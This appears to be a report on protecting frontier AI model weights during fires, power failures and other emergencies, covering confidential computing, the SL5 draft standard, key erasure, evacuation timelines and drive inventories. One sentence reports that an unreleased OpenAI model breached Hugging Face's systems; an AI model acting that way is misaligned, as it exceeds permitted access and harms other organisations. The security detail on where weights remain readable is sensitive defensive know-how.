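Methods for computing on encrypted weights are still too slow for large models. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that a server copies the weights into accelerator memory when the service starts and leaves them there until the service stops, which may be a long time.

Confidential computing on current accelerators encrypts data on its way to the chip and controls which programs may read the chip's memory. The weights inside that memory stay unencrypted, because decrypting them for every calculation would slow the model too much. Confidential computing protects well against a hacked operating system or a curious cloud employee working remotely. It offers much less protection against someone who attacks the hardware itself, and Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial designs are not meant to resist physical attacks.

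This gap is a smaller concern for a laboratory planning for evacuations, because a stranger with a few minutes beside a rack is far more likely to steal a drive than extract weights from a running chip. The gap matters more if an insider has had months to prepare, or if outsiders control the building for days.

Many machines lack even this protection. Jain and colleagues put the slowdown from confidential computing at about 10 to 20 per cent and say that most models run without it for this reason. VentureBeat cites a survey in which 18 per cent of organisations already used confidential computing and another 57 per cent were piloting it, though an industry group that promotes the technology helped to produce the survey. Both findings could be true, since an organisation may use confidential computing for its payroll but not for its AI models.

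Jain and colleagues offer software that scatters the weights around the accelerator's memory so that a raw copy would be hard to reassemble. They say they aim to make theft harder, not impossible, and the method fails if the attacker controls the server's own software. A tamper-proof hardware module for weights would be a stronger protection. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked developing such a module eighth in importance among the field's tasks, and confidential computing fourth.

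The table shows what a person at the site would find while the machines are running and what would remain after every source of power failed.

| Place | While running | After a complete loss of power |
|---|---|---|
| Storage drive | Encrypted files | The same encrypted files |
| Key management system | Keys inside dedicated hardware | Keys, if the hardware has permanent storage |
| Server memory during loading | The data key and readable weights, inside the trusted environment if there is one | Nothing, after a short time |
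| Accelerator memory | Readable weights, behind access controls if confidential computing is on | Nothing, after a short time |
| Laptops, crash dumps and leftover training files | Possibly readable weights or keys | The same |

### What the SL5 standard would add

The first draft of the SL5 standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, would put the most sensitive models in "weight enclaves", groups of machines inside a network with no outside connections. Each enclave has to fit in one building, and hardware at the boundary limits how fast data can leave.

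The draft gives no figure for the limit. If a laboratory set it at about 0.5 megabits per second, copying a two-terabyte model would take about a year. If an emergency then stopped all monitoring for eight hours, a thief could take less than 0.1 per cent of the file. Even if the thief had first compressed the weights to a tenth of their size, the share would be below 1 per cent.

The same connection could carry about 16,000 tokens of text a second, at roughly four bytes each. That might serve a few hundred people reading answers at once, but not a product with millions of users. Such a limit therefore suits a model that a laboratory keeps for its own research, the main use Thiergart and colleagues have in mind. They acknowledge that the limit works only if the model is much larger than the output that must leave the enclave.

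Anything too big to send over the connection has to leave on encrypted drives. An employee could therefore be carrying weights through the building, with permission, when a fire alarm sounds. The employee should keep walking, provided the decryption key travels separately.

Inside a weight enclave, accelerators run only code that the laboratory has tested and signed, and engineers may not write and run code interactively. An engineer could not improvise a repair during an outage, so the laboratory would need to sign its repair tools beforehand.

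The draft also requires tamper protection wherever an accelerator holds readable data. A chip that detects an attack may erase that data. Chips with all the required features may not be available in time, which the draft lists as an open question. Laboratories have to tell chip makers what they need during chip design, because nobody can add these features afterwards.

The physical rules build on those for SCIFs, the rooms where the US government handles classified intelligence. The racks in a weight enclave must weaken escaping radio signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold cut in power. The draft leaves open whether a smaller reduction would be enough. Every entrance and exit of the secure area has a control vestibule. At least two authorised people must be present at all times, and anyone without the highest level of vetting needs a constant escort. Guards have 5 or 15 minutes to respond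 to an intrusion alarm, depending on how the site stores its secrets.

### What the SL5 draft says about emergencies

The draft's only exception for safety codes is for windows, which it forbids unless a code requires one. Even then, the window must be shielded and must not open, so it would be useless as a way out. However, codes seldom rely on windows for escape from a server hall.

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues has no rules for evacuating the secure area, admitting rescuers, or suspending a security measure and restoring it later. Its closest passage is NIST's caution about waiting for a second person's approval, reprinted without additions.

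Several rules would not work in a fire if staff followed them literally. Each firefighter would need a highly vetted escort, and the ban on wireless devices would cover firefighters' radios. A vestibule at every exit could also conflict with the 2027 building code, which allows only one on the way out. A sensible guard would admit a fire crew with radios anyway, but guards should not have to make that decision at the door.

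The omission may be less serious than it looks. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, and it supplements NIST's catalogue, so NIST's controls on fire protection and emergency power still apply. The draft also adopts an "applicable subset" of the SCIF rules. Those rules require facilities to have an emergency plan and to admit rescuers, but the draft does not specify whether its subset includes these requirements.

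The next version could settle the matter by adopting the SCIF emergency rules explicitly. This should not be left until later, because laboratories have to decide where to put exits and vestibules years in advance. They also need an early answer on whether separate secure areas may share power, cooling and fire suppression, which the draft leaves open. If they do, one fire could shut down all of them. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft on threats and security gaps in AI data centres generally, could also address these questions.

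### A data centre built only to run models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a simpler kind of building that would run finished models at SL5 but not train them. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, connected in places by data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. Engineers would formally verify the most critical components, meaning they would prove mathematically that each one behaves as specified.

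RAND believes that companies can build such centres now with proven technology. In 2024, it judged that SL5 was out of reach for everyone. Its new view is also more optimistic than the SL5 draft, which aims for 2028 or 2029. Much of the difference is probably because a centre that runs fixed software on finished models has little need for new code or visiting engineers, whereas the SL5 draft also has to accommodate training and research. RAND has not built one of these centres, and it recommends starting with detailed designs and prototypes.

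Fixed software and restricted physical access should also help in an emergency, because fewer people will be inside and fewer will have a reason to enter. But the same limits make repairs harder. RAND recommends the centres for uses such as national security and emergency response, and people doing that work may need the model most during a disaster that also hits the building.

### What the laboratories have promised

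OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists fairly concrete protections for unreleased weights. OpenAI encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, monitors them continuously, logs access, and requires a second login factor and approval by more than one person. Access controls and inspections protect the buildings. The framework does not specify a RAND security level or how many people must approve what.

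OpenAI wrote this document to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and describes its own approach to severe risks in a separate Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August, after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's commitments may therefore change.

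Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to keep or improve its existing protections, which it calls ASL-3. Anthropic also promises to complete "moonshot" research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers. It recommends that the whole industry adopt protection roughly equal to RAND's SL4 once models reach certain dangerous capabilities, but says it cannot commit to meeting that standard on its own. The goals in its separate safety roadmap are public targets rather than firm commitments.

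Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra precautions. An earlier version (Google DeepMind, 2025) recommended a security level for each. The April 2026 version introduced a stricter "Security Level 2+". A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes that change but criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

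OpenAI's framework and the main sections of Anthropic's policy do not mention fires, evacuations or power cuts. This does not show that either company is unprepared, because fire codes apply to their buildings anyway and publishing the details of security during an evacuation would help thieves. But outsiders cannot tell whether a promise such as requiring approval from several people still holds when half of those people have left the building.

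One of Anthropic's commitments could apply to emergencies, though it doesn't mention them. Its regular risk reports must describe noteworthy departures, even temporary ones, from the protections it previously described. If Anthropic suspended an important security measure during a fire, the next report should mention it. US nuclear plants have a similar duty, but they report to a regulator. Anthropic decides for itself which departures are noteworthy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind could adopt the same rule without revealing anything about their buildings.

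### Erasing keys when an alarm sounds

A laboratory could program its servers to erase their encryption keys whenever a building alarm sounds. Anyone who then reached a server could not use it to decrypt stored files. The erasure would take a moment, and nobody would have to stay behind to lock anything.

Erasing the keys does not protect weights that the server has already decrypted. A well-designed server may not have a key to erase, because it can discard the data key once it has loaded the model. To protect the decrypted weights, the laboratory also has to clear the accelerators' memory, which stops the model. Clearing the memory is quick. VentureBeat reports a memory speed of about 8 terabytes per second for each chip in one of Nvidia's Blackwell systems. At full speed, eight such chips sharing a two-terabyte model evenly could each overwrite their 250 gigabytes in about 0.03 seconds.

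A complete loss of power also clears the same memory, so automatic clearing adds little in a fire where the crew cuts all the power. A blackout in the street usually does not clear it, because batteries and generators keep the servers running. Automatic clearing helps most when people leave but the machines stay on, as might happen with a gas leak or smoke in another part of the building. It does not affect a laptop or a forgotten training file.

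After the emergency, the servers restart and request their keys through attestation as usual. If the key management system released the keys immediately, a server could reload the weights while the building was still empty, and clearing the weights earlier would have achieved little. The system should therefore withhold all keys from the site until two people have confirmed that it is secure. A training run then continues from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model, and loses any progress made since.

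When an alarm sounds, the key management system can stop issuing keys to the site while the servers that are already running carry on. Nobody can then start a new copy of the model there, even if the laboratory clears nothing from memory, and a false alarm disrupts nothing unless a server restarts. But readable weights remain in the running accelerators, protected by locked doors and whatever access controls the chips have.

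Refusing new keys is the better response to an ordinary fire alarm. Clearing memory makes more sense when there is specific evidence of an attack, such as someone opening a rack when no authorised person is in the room. The laboratory can then clear only the affected machines. Firefighters who opened a rack would also trigger this, but that is acceptable because clearing the memory would not hinder them and the laboratory would have another copy of the weights.

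### What false alarms would cost

If every fire alarm cleared the accelerators, anyone who set one off could stop the service, which is also the drawback of destroying drives. A laboratory can separate the two systems, so that an alarm empties the building at once but does not by itself clear the accelerators. It cannot solve the problem by making fire alarms harder to use, because people's lives depend on them.

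To estimate the cost of leaving them connected, suppose that a site has 20,000 accelerators worth $3 an hour each, and that four false alarms a year stop all of them for 45 minutes:

20,000 × $3 × 0.75 × 4 = $180,000 a year

Each alarm costs $45,000. Running the same accelerators all year would cost about $526 million, so the annual loss from alarms is roughly 0.03 per cent of that. These are round numbers chosen for illustration, and the loss depends most on the number of alarms. If someone deliberately caused one every week, it would reach $2.34 million a year.

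The estimate covers only idle accelerators, not lost customers, engineers' time or machines that fail to restart. If the site were training a model and saved a checkpoint every hour, each alarm would also destroy half an hour of work on average, adding $30,000 per alarm, or $120,000 a year. The 45 minutes may also be too low if the people who must approve the restart are hard to reach.

A theft might cost the laboratory roughly what it spent on training, which RAND puts at nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra. At that figure, preventing one theft in about 1,100 years would justify spending $180,000 a year. The true loss could be smaller, because the laboratory would still have its own copy, or far greater if the thief used the model to cause serious harm.

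However, this comparison overstates the value of automatic clearing, because refusing new keys provides part of the same protection at almost no cost. The $180,000 buys only the extra protection for weights in running accelerators. There is no public record of anyone trying to take those weights during an alarm.

The calculation also assumes that an outage costs only money, which would be wrong if a hospital or an emergency service relied on the model.

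## What procedure would protect both people and weights?

When an alarm sounds, everyone should leave at once. Drive encryption and doors that lock behind the last person protect the weights, while guards watch the building from outside. After the fire service hands the building back, the server hall should stay closed until staff have counted its drives.

No AI laboratory appears to have published such a procedure. The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* (2026) are a foundation for detailed advice on physical security that the association has not yet published. US military bases, however, have published plans for buildings that hold classified material. A one-page plan from Joint Base San Antonio (2024), in Texas, forbids staff to endanger life, with the word "NEVER" in capitals. Marine Corps Air Station Beaufort's *Emergency Action Plan (EAP)*, from South Carolina,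 also bars anyone from risking death or injury to save classified material from a fire. Neither plan cites a real fire in which it worked, so they are better evidence of what an organisation can expect of its staff than of what prevents theft.

A laboratory can adapt these plans into a procedure with four stages: preparation, response, return and review.

### Preparation

One person on each shift, who could be called the safety lead, should be in charge of everyone's safety. In CISA's *Occupant Emergency Programs* (2024), a guide for US federal buildings, a "designated official" decides when to evacuate and when people may return, and has deputies so that someone is always available. The Department of Energy's *Comprehensive Emergency Management System* (2026) also requires a named director, with alternates, who can act without delay. At one large building in the Washington area, the immigration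 service appoints an official for each day, who holds a morning meeting to fill the other emergency jobs. This arrangement would suit a data centre that works in shifts. The security manager would direct the guards but could not overrule the safety lead about leaving the building.

CISA also recommends coordinating the plan with the fire service, the building's owner and the security company. They need to agree on which entrance responders will use, where the keys are and who will meet the responders. Under the San Antonio plan, someone waits at the entrance with the best access and directs responders from there.

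Architects should place the rooms that hold weights away from the main exit routes. People evacuating the offices then won't pass those rooms, so anyone heading towards them will stand out. This is a proposal, as no building code requires it for security.

Escorts are harder to prepare. At the US embassy in Moscow in 1991, Marines had to stop escorting firefighters after about half an hour, when their respirators ran out. A laboratory could equip its escorts to stay longer, but US workplace rules require a medical evaluation, a fitted mask and training for anyone who wears breathing apparatus. Firefighters may also have to rescue an escort who enters smoke. Equipping escorts is therefore suitable only for large sites with their own trained fire brigade. At other sites, the escort should stop where the clean air ends and note who goes past.

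Most other staff need to learn only to leave immediately. Under NIST's 2024 emergency guide for its campus in Gaithersburg, Maryland, people should leave equipment in a safe state "if time permits" and close the door. Under the two military plans, staff should also lock up classified material when they can do so safely. A laboratory with self-locking doors and screens can drop that step, though this too is a proposal.

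The laboratory also needs to keep an up-to-date list of every drive, by serial number, at another site. During a bomb threat, staff at Marine Corps Air Station Beaufort carry their records of classified material out of the building. Laboratory staff would not have to do this if the list were already stored elsewhere.

### Response

Once people are leaving, the guards' job is to watch the outside doors. The Beaufort plan has staff watch the surrounding area if a fire forces them to leave. NIST tells people to move at least 25 yards (75 feet) from a building, but CISA reports that first responders typically recommend an assembly point at least 528 feet away, which is too far for a guard to reliably see who enters a door. Cameras on standby power can show who enters, and the fire commander can tell guards how close they may safely stand.

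Guards let fire crews in immediately. Under the Beaufort plan, staff try to collect the names and identification numbers of emergency personnel only after the emergency ends. In the meantime, a guard can write down the number of each fire engine and ask the dispatcher to confirm it by phone. The proposed check would expose some impostors without delaying anyone at the door.

No one needs to stay behind with the machines, because the key management system stops issuing keys to the site when the alarm sounds. No published rule requires this cutoff either.

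The safety lead then has to find out who is missing. Exit doors open without a card, so the door log shows who entered the server hall but not who left it. CISA describes an automated system at a US health agency that messages everyone who has used a badge in the building in the past 24 hours and asks for a reply. In an October 2023 drill, the message went out within six minutes of the alarm, and the system had accounted for about 80 per cent of occupants within another 12 minutes. At that rate, a site with 50 people would still have about ten unaccounted for, and firefighters might be searching for them. A supervisor with a paper list could probably check a small team faster.

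### A cardiac arrest in a server hall

The times in this example and the next two are illustrative. They assume a US data centre with guards on duty day and night.

| Minute | What happens | Who decides | What opens | What stays locked | What staff record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A technician collapses; a colleague calls for help and starts chest compressions | The colleague | Nothing | Hall and racks | Time of the call |
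| 2 | A first aider brings a defibrillator | Guard desk | Hall door, with the first aider's card | Racks and other rooms | Card entry |
| 8 | An ambulance reaches the gate | Gate guard, under a standing rule | Gate, without a search | Building doors | Vehicle number |
| 10 | An escort brings the crew to the patient | Escort | Each door on the route | Racks and other rooms | Door openings |
| 25 | The crew leaves with the patient | Paramedics | The same doors, with someone watching each | Racks and other rooms | Time of departure |
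| 35 | Guards check the hall | Security manager | Nothing | Hall, until the check is finished | Crew's names; any open rack or missing drive |

The first ten minutes of a cardiac arrest require at least three people besides the patient: one to give chest compressions, one to fetch the defibrillator and one to meet the ambulance. NIST asks whoever is with the patient to stay until medical staff release them, so that person can't also escort the ambulance crew.

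A strict two-person rule, like the one in the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues, could interfere with helping someone in a medical emergency. If one of the two people in the secure area collapses, the other is alone and in breach of the rule. The laboratory should write down in advance that the colleague stays and helps, and that the next authorised person to arrive takes the place of the person who collapsed.

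The stretcher may also be too long to fit in a control vestibule with both doors shut, in which case staff need to use the override and hold both open. The US specifications for secret rooms, *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec*, allow an outer door to stay open if a cleared person watches it continuously, which is a sensible rule to copy.

### Smoke in a server hall

| Minute | What happens | Who decides | What opens | What stays locked | What staff or systems record |
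|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A smoke detector activates | Nobody; the alarm and locks respond automatically | Exits, stair doors and the vestibule interlock | Hall door from the corridor, racks, and street doors from outside | Detector and door signals |
| 1 | People leave and the hall door closes | Each person | Exits, from the inside | As before | Door openings |
| 4 | Guards take up positions outside | Safety lead for people; security manager for guards | Site gate | As before | Which guard is watching each door |
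| 8 | The fire crew arrives | Fire commander | Any room the crew needs, including the hall | Racks, unless the crew needs them open | Engine numbers and keys handed over |
| 18 | Supervisors report who is missing | Safety lead, who tells the commander | Nothing more | As before | Names and last known locations |
| 60 | The fire is out; the crew checks for hot spots | Fire commander | Hall, for the crew | Rooms the crew has finished with | Who goes in and out |
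| 120 | The commander hands the building back | Safety lead for people; security manager for the hall | Offices and corridors that are safe | Hall, with two guards | Time of handover and responders' names |

The security manager has little control between minutes 8 and 120. A guard may ask the commander whether the crew still needs a door open, but has to accept the answer. If the commander orders everyone away from the building, the guards leave too and the building is monitored by camera.

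The safety lead should give the commander the names of missing people before discussing the machines. If the commander later asks what else matters in the building, the safety lead can say that the laboratory has another copy of the weights and that crews may use as much water as they need.

### A login outage during a power failure

A power failure at Cloudflare in November 2023 shows how quickly several protections can fail together. It hit a data centre that the company rented from Flexential in the Hillsboro area of Oregon (Cloudflare, 2023). One of the building's two grid connections had gone down earlier that night. A fault then cut the other and shut down all ten generators. The batteries should have lasted about ten minutes but began to fail after four.

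Flexential's staff told Cloudflare unofficially that the door access system had no battery backup, which slowed the manual restart of the generators. The night shift was security staff and one technician who had been in the job for a week. The generators restarted 64 minutes after Cloudflare lost contact with the building. Some of this is Cloudflare's informed guesswork, since Flexential had not yet fully explained what happened.

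The following example uses similar timing and adds a login service that fails with the power.

| Minute | What happens | Who decides | What opens | What stays locked | What staff record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The grid supply and generators fail; batteries take over | Nobody | Nothing | Hall and electrical rooms | Time of the power alarm |
| 4 | The batteries fail; servers, card readers and the login service stop | Safety lead, on whether people should leave | Exits from the inside; stair doors | Hall from the corridor; racks | Events, on paper at the guard desk |
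| 10 | A technician goes to restart the generators | Safety lead | Generator room, with a metal key | Hall | Who took which key |
| 20 | An engineer elsewhere confirms that the main and standby logins are down | Operations and security managers together | Break-glass access to the login system | Key management system | Both approvals; every action in the session |
| 45 | Repair staff arrive | Guard, using a printed list with photographs | Electrical rooms | Hall | Names and times |
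| 65 | The generators restart | Safety lead | Nothing | Keys to the weights | Which servers restart |
| 90 | Two people confirm that the hall is secure | Operations and security managers together | Key management system, for this site | Break-glass account, with new login details | The check and the release of keys |

The metal key matters most in the first 20 minutes. A laboratory should keep one for the generator and electrical rooms at the guard desk, under a numbered seal so that guards notice if someone has used it. The key to the server hall should be under a separate seal, because nobody has to enter the hall to restore power.

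The servers can restart at minute 65 but can't load the weights until the two managers release the keys at minute 90. This makes the outage about 25 minutes longer but allows time to check that nobody tampered with the hall while it was dark.

### Return

When the fire commander hands a building back, the safety lead decides which parts people may enter, leaving the server hall until last. Under the plan from Marine Corps Air Station Beaufort, guards lock the vault after the all-clear, and two of them stay in the secure area until the security manager or an assistant completes an inventory. A laboratory should post its guards outside the hall if the air inside is still hazardous, as it was after the Waltham fire.

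Immediately after the emergency, staff first list everyone who went in, as staff at Joint Base San Antonio do for all responders who had access to rooms containing classified material. The laboratory can then compare its list with the fire commander's. If a name appears on only one list, somebody should call the fire department, though most mismatches will be mistakes made in a hurry.

Two people then count the drives, not just the servers, against the off-site list, because a thief can remove one drive and leave the server in place. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the US think tank FAI, points out that a checkpoint is both the means of recovering a long training run and "a portable copy of the model". It adds that existing standards do not adequately cover access to checkpoints. Drives that hold checkpoints should therefore come first in the count.

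Suppose the hall has 2,000 drives and a pair of employees needs 15 seconds to scan each one. The count would take one pair 8 hours and 20 minutes, or four pairs just over two hours. A working server can list its own drives' serial numbers within seconds, so staff could limit the hand count to machines that are off, damaged or reporting a change. This proposed shortcut depends on nobody having tampered with the servers.

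#### Inspecting the machines

At San Antonio, staff inspect safes for signs of tampering. Laboratory staff would similarly check for broken seals, open panels and unfamiliar devices plugged into servers or network cables. This physical inspection is necessary because attestation, the remote check of a server's software before it receives a key, may miss a device that only monitors traffic on a cable. Any machine opened without a known reason should stay disconnected until a specialist has examined it.

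#### Changing keys and logins

*ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec* requires a facility to change its locks when a key is lost or may have been copied, and advises changing a combination that an outsider may have learned. At a laboratory, this applies to any metal key or access card lent to responders and every break-glass password that staff used.

If a drive is missing, encrypting the laboratory's remaining copies with a new key doesn't protect the stolen one, which still opens with the old key. The laboratory has to destroy every copy of the old key. If the drive also holds the encrypted data key, the thief needs only the master key that unlocks it. In that case, the laboratory should create a new master key, use it to protect everything it still needs, and destroy the old one. Nobody could then read the stolen drive unless the thief had already obtained a key.

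#### Damaged drives

A specialist may be able to recover data from a drive that no longer works after a fire. Cobrapost's *Tata Delhi Data Centre Fire Causes "Extensive Damage", Google Ops Hit* (2026) reports that damage from a fire at a shared data centre in Delhi made data recovery difficult. Difficult recovery may still be possible, so a laboratory should treat weights on a fire-damaged drive as recoverable.

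Staff can photograph each damaged drive, record its serial number and seal it in a numbered container. Two people sign whenever the container changes hands. This proposal is based on ordinary evidence handling.

The Defense Department checklist reproduced by STIG Viewer refers sites to NIST's guidelines on erasing storage media and the National Security Agency's manual on storage devices for instructions on destruction. Software can't wipe a drive that no longer responds, but NIST accepts destroying the encryption key as erasure if the drive encrypted everything from the start and no copy of the key remains. For frontier weights, a laboratory should also shred the drive, because this costs little and protects the weights if someone mishandled the key.

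The laboratory should not shred damaged equipment until the fire investigator and its own lawyers agree, because an investigator or a court may need the equipment as evidence. Until then, it stays in sealed containers in a locked room.

#### Investigators, insurers and repair firms

An investigator may have a legal right to enter while the fire service still controls the building, but by then the air is usually clear enough for an escort to stay in the room. If the investigator wants to take a server, the laboratory can ask to remove the drives first or to have the examination done on site. Staff should not remove the drives without asking, since that could spoil the evidence. If the laboratory must by law hand over the drives, it should get a receipt listing each serial number and keep the encryption keys.

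*ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec* has no special rule for insurers, so its ordinary visitor rules are the closest guide. Visitors show government-issued identification and sign a log, and those without clearance need an escort. After paying for a total loss, an insurer often has the right to sell what remains. We therefore propose that the laboratory get the insurer to agree, ideally when buying or renewing the policy, to exclude storage devices from this sale and to accept photographs and a record of destruction.

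The rules for repair firms are more detailed. The specifications recommend using cleared repair staff as far as possible and require facilities to control computerised diagnostic equipment so that no secrets leave on it. When office equipment is beyond repair, staff erase its temporary memory and remove its disks and permanent memory for destruction. A laboratory can apply the same rule to servers. It also needs a warranty that lets it keep failed drives, because manufacturers often expect customers to return them for replacements.

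### Searching people at the assembly point

Guards could move the usual exit searches to the assembly point. Classified facilities search people under the *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec*, which lets guards screen visitors, staff and their belongings to deter them from taking out secret material, if the procedure is documented and the accrediting official has approved it.

A private company has less freedom. Its right to search employees depends largely on their contracts and local law, and a guard who physically stops someone from leaving may be detaining them unlawfully. The company may also have to pay employees for the time searches take. In *Frlekin v. Apple* (2020), the California Supreme Court ruled that the time shop workers spent on compulsory bag searches counted as working time.

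Delay is a stronger objection. Four guards who take a minute per person would need 50 minutes to search 200 people, some of whom will be injured, frightened or without a coat. CISA warns that assembly points may be targets for attack, which is a reason to move a crowd on instead of holding it in a queue. People who expect a long search may also go back for their coats when the alarm sounds, or slip away and leave the safety lead thinking they are still inside.

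A thief could avoid the search anyway by not going to the assembly point. The laboratory would do better to check only the few people who were in the server hall when the alarm sounded, using the door log to identify them. They have already accepted a ban on personal devices there. A male or female guard, as each person prefers, can check their bags indoors and in private, after the headcount and after anyone who needs a doctor has seen one. If somebody refuses, the guard records the refusal and lets them go, and staff count the drives in that person's area first. This narrower check is still a proposal, and a lawyer should review it in each place where the laboratory works.

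### Sites with few staff

A small site can't fill all the roles in these examples, especially at night. The San Antonio plan has staff combine tasks when few people are available, but it is "not intended to be carried out by a single individual". CISA describes a 40-storey building with 30 government tenants where managers stopped assigning roles to named people because they couldn't guarantee who would be in on a given day. The tenants now train their staff in the tasks so that whoever is present can do them.

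If only two people are on duty, they should get out, call the fire service and meet the crew, in that order. They should guard the doors only after that, with help from cameras watched at another site. The laboratory can hire a security company to send guards. *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec* lists what such an agreement should cover, including how quickly the guards arrive, what they do and how long they must stay. The guards need to stay until the inventory is finished, which may be the next day.

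If a site can't arrange even that, the laboratory should not run its most valuable models there. The site could still store encrypted files, provided the keys are elsewhere.

### Rented data centres

In a rented building, the landlord usually controls the outer doors, the alarms and the power. Cloudflare was a fairly large tenant at the Oregon site, using about 10 per cent of its capacity, but the landlord, Flexential, started its generators nearly three hours before the failure without telling Cloudflare. Cloudflare learned that the power had failed when its routers disappeared from the network. Flexential's first message came 44 minutes later.

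The tenant can't take over evacuation decisions, and it shouldn't want to, because conflicting orders from two organisations would be dangerous. It can put its own locks on the cage or room around its machines and give the landlord a sealed key for firefighters. It can also keep the encryption keys out of the building, so that the landlord never holds what it would need to read the weights.

The rest depends on the contract. When US intelligence agencies share a secret facility, they sign an agreement that sets out the responsibilities of host and tenant. A laboratory's lease could require the landlord to:

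- report any alarm or switch to backup power within minutes;
- keep door locks and cameras on standby power;
- leave the tenant's machines where they are unless safety requires moving them;
- let the tenant's staff attend the return and count their drives;
- take part in a joint drill every year.

A small tenant may not be able to get all of these proposed terms. Even a good contract does not bind the fire service, which may move or damage any tenant's equipment to reach a fire.

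### Drills

A drill shows anyone watching where people gather, how many guards appear and how long they take. Laboratories still need drills, because people who have never practised leaving may get lost in smoke. To reveal less, they can have everyone practise the evacuation but have only a small group rehearse the guards' positions, the drive count and the release of keys, in a tabletop exercise. Guards can also stand in different places at each drill.

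Written plans may reveal more than drills do. The plan from Marine Corps Air Station Beaufort is on the public web and describes where staff keep the tools for destroying equipment. A laboratory should leave such details out of the version it gives to all employees and keep them on a separate sheet for the people who need them.

A drill can also be an opportunity for theft, because it empties the building at a time some employees know in advance. Guards should watch the doors as they would in a fire, and staff should check a sample of drives afterwards. Nobody should erase a real key to test the procedure. The Beaufort plan's instruction to erase a key processor includes the warning "Never during a drill!" A laboratory can test erasure on a spare machine instead.

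Some faults appear only when a whole site goes down. Before the 2023 failure, Cloudflare had tested taking its two other Oregon data centres offline, but never the entire Flexential site. It discovered during the real outage that services elsewhere depended on systems that existed only at Flexential. A laboratory should at least once cut off a whole site, including its key management system, and confirm that the second system can take over.

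### Review

CISA recommends following each emergency or drill with a record of what went wrong and what needs correcting. A laboratory's reviewers should also confirm that every emergency permission has ended and every door is back to normal. They need records to do this. *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec* requires alarm systems to store at least six months of events, or print them as they happen, and requires facilities to keep alarm records for two years. These are reasonable minimums for a laboratory, since a theft may go undetected for months.

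A laboratory could check whether the procedure is improving by timing a few steps. For people, it would measure how long after the alarm the last person gets out and how long after the alarm the safety lead has accounted for everyone. For the weights, it would measure three times from the handover, ending when guards have secured the hall, when staff have finished counting drives and when staff have replaced every emergency key and password. These measures are proposals, and there is no published data from AI laboratories on which to base targets. The health agency's figure of 80 per cent within about 18 minutes is a rough starting point for the headcount.

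The laboratory should measure security response times only from when the fire commander hands the building back. If it measured them from the alarm, a manager could improve the figures by sending someone in before then. For the same reason, the laboratory should never accept a slower evacuation in order to count the drives sooner.

Time to restore service is also worth tracking, because a long outage puts pressure on managers to skip the checks. Cloudflare's experience suggests that preparation can greatly reduce this time. After a power failure in November 2023, the services it moved to backup sites took more than six hours to stabilise. Cloudflare's *Major data center power failure (again)* reports that when the power failed again in March 2024, many of its main services were running within minutes, though its analytics took until later that day.
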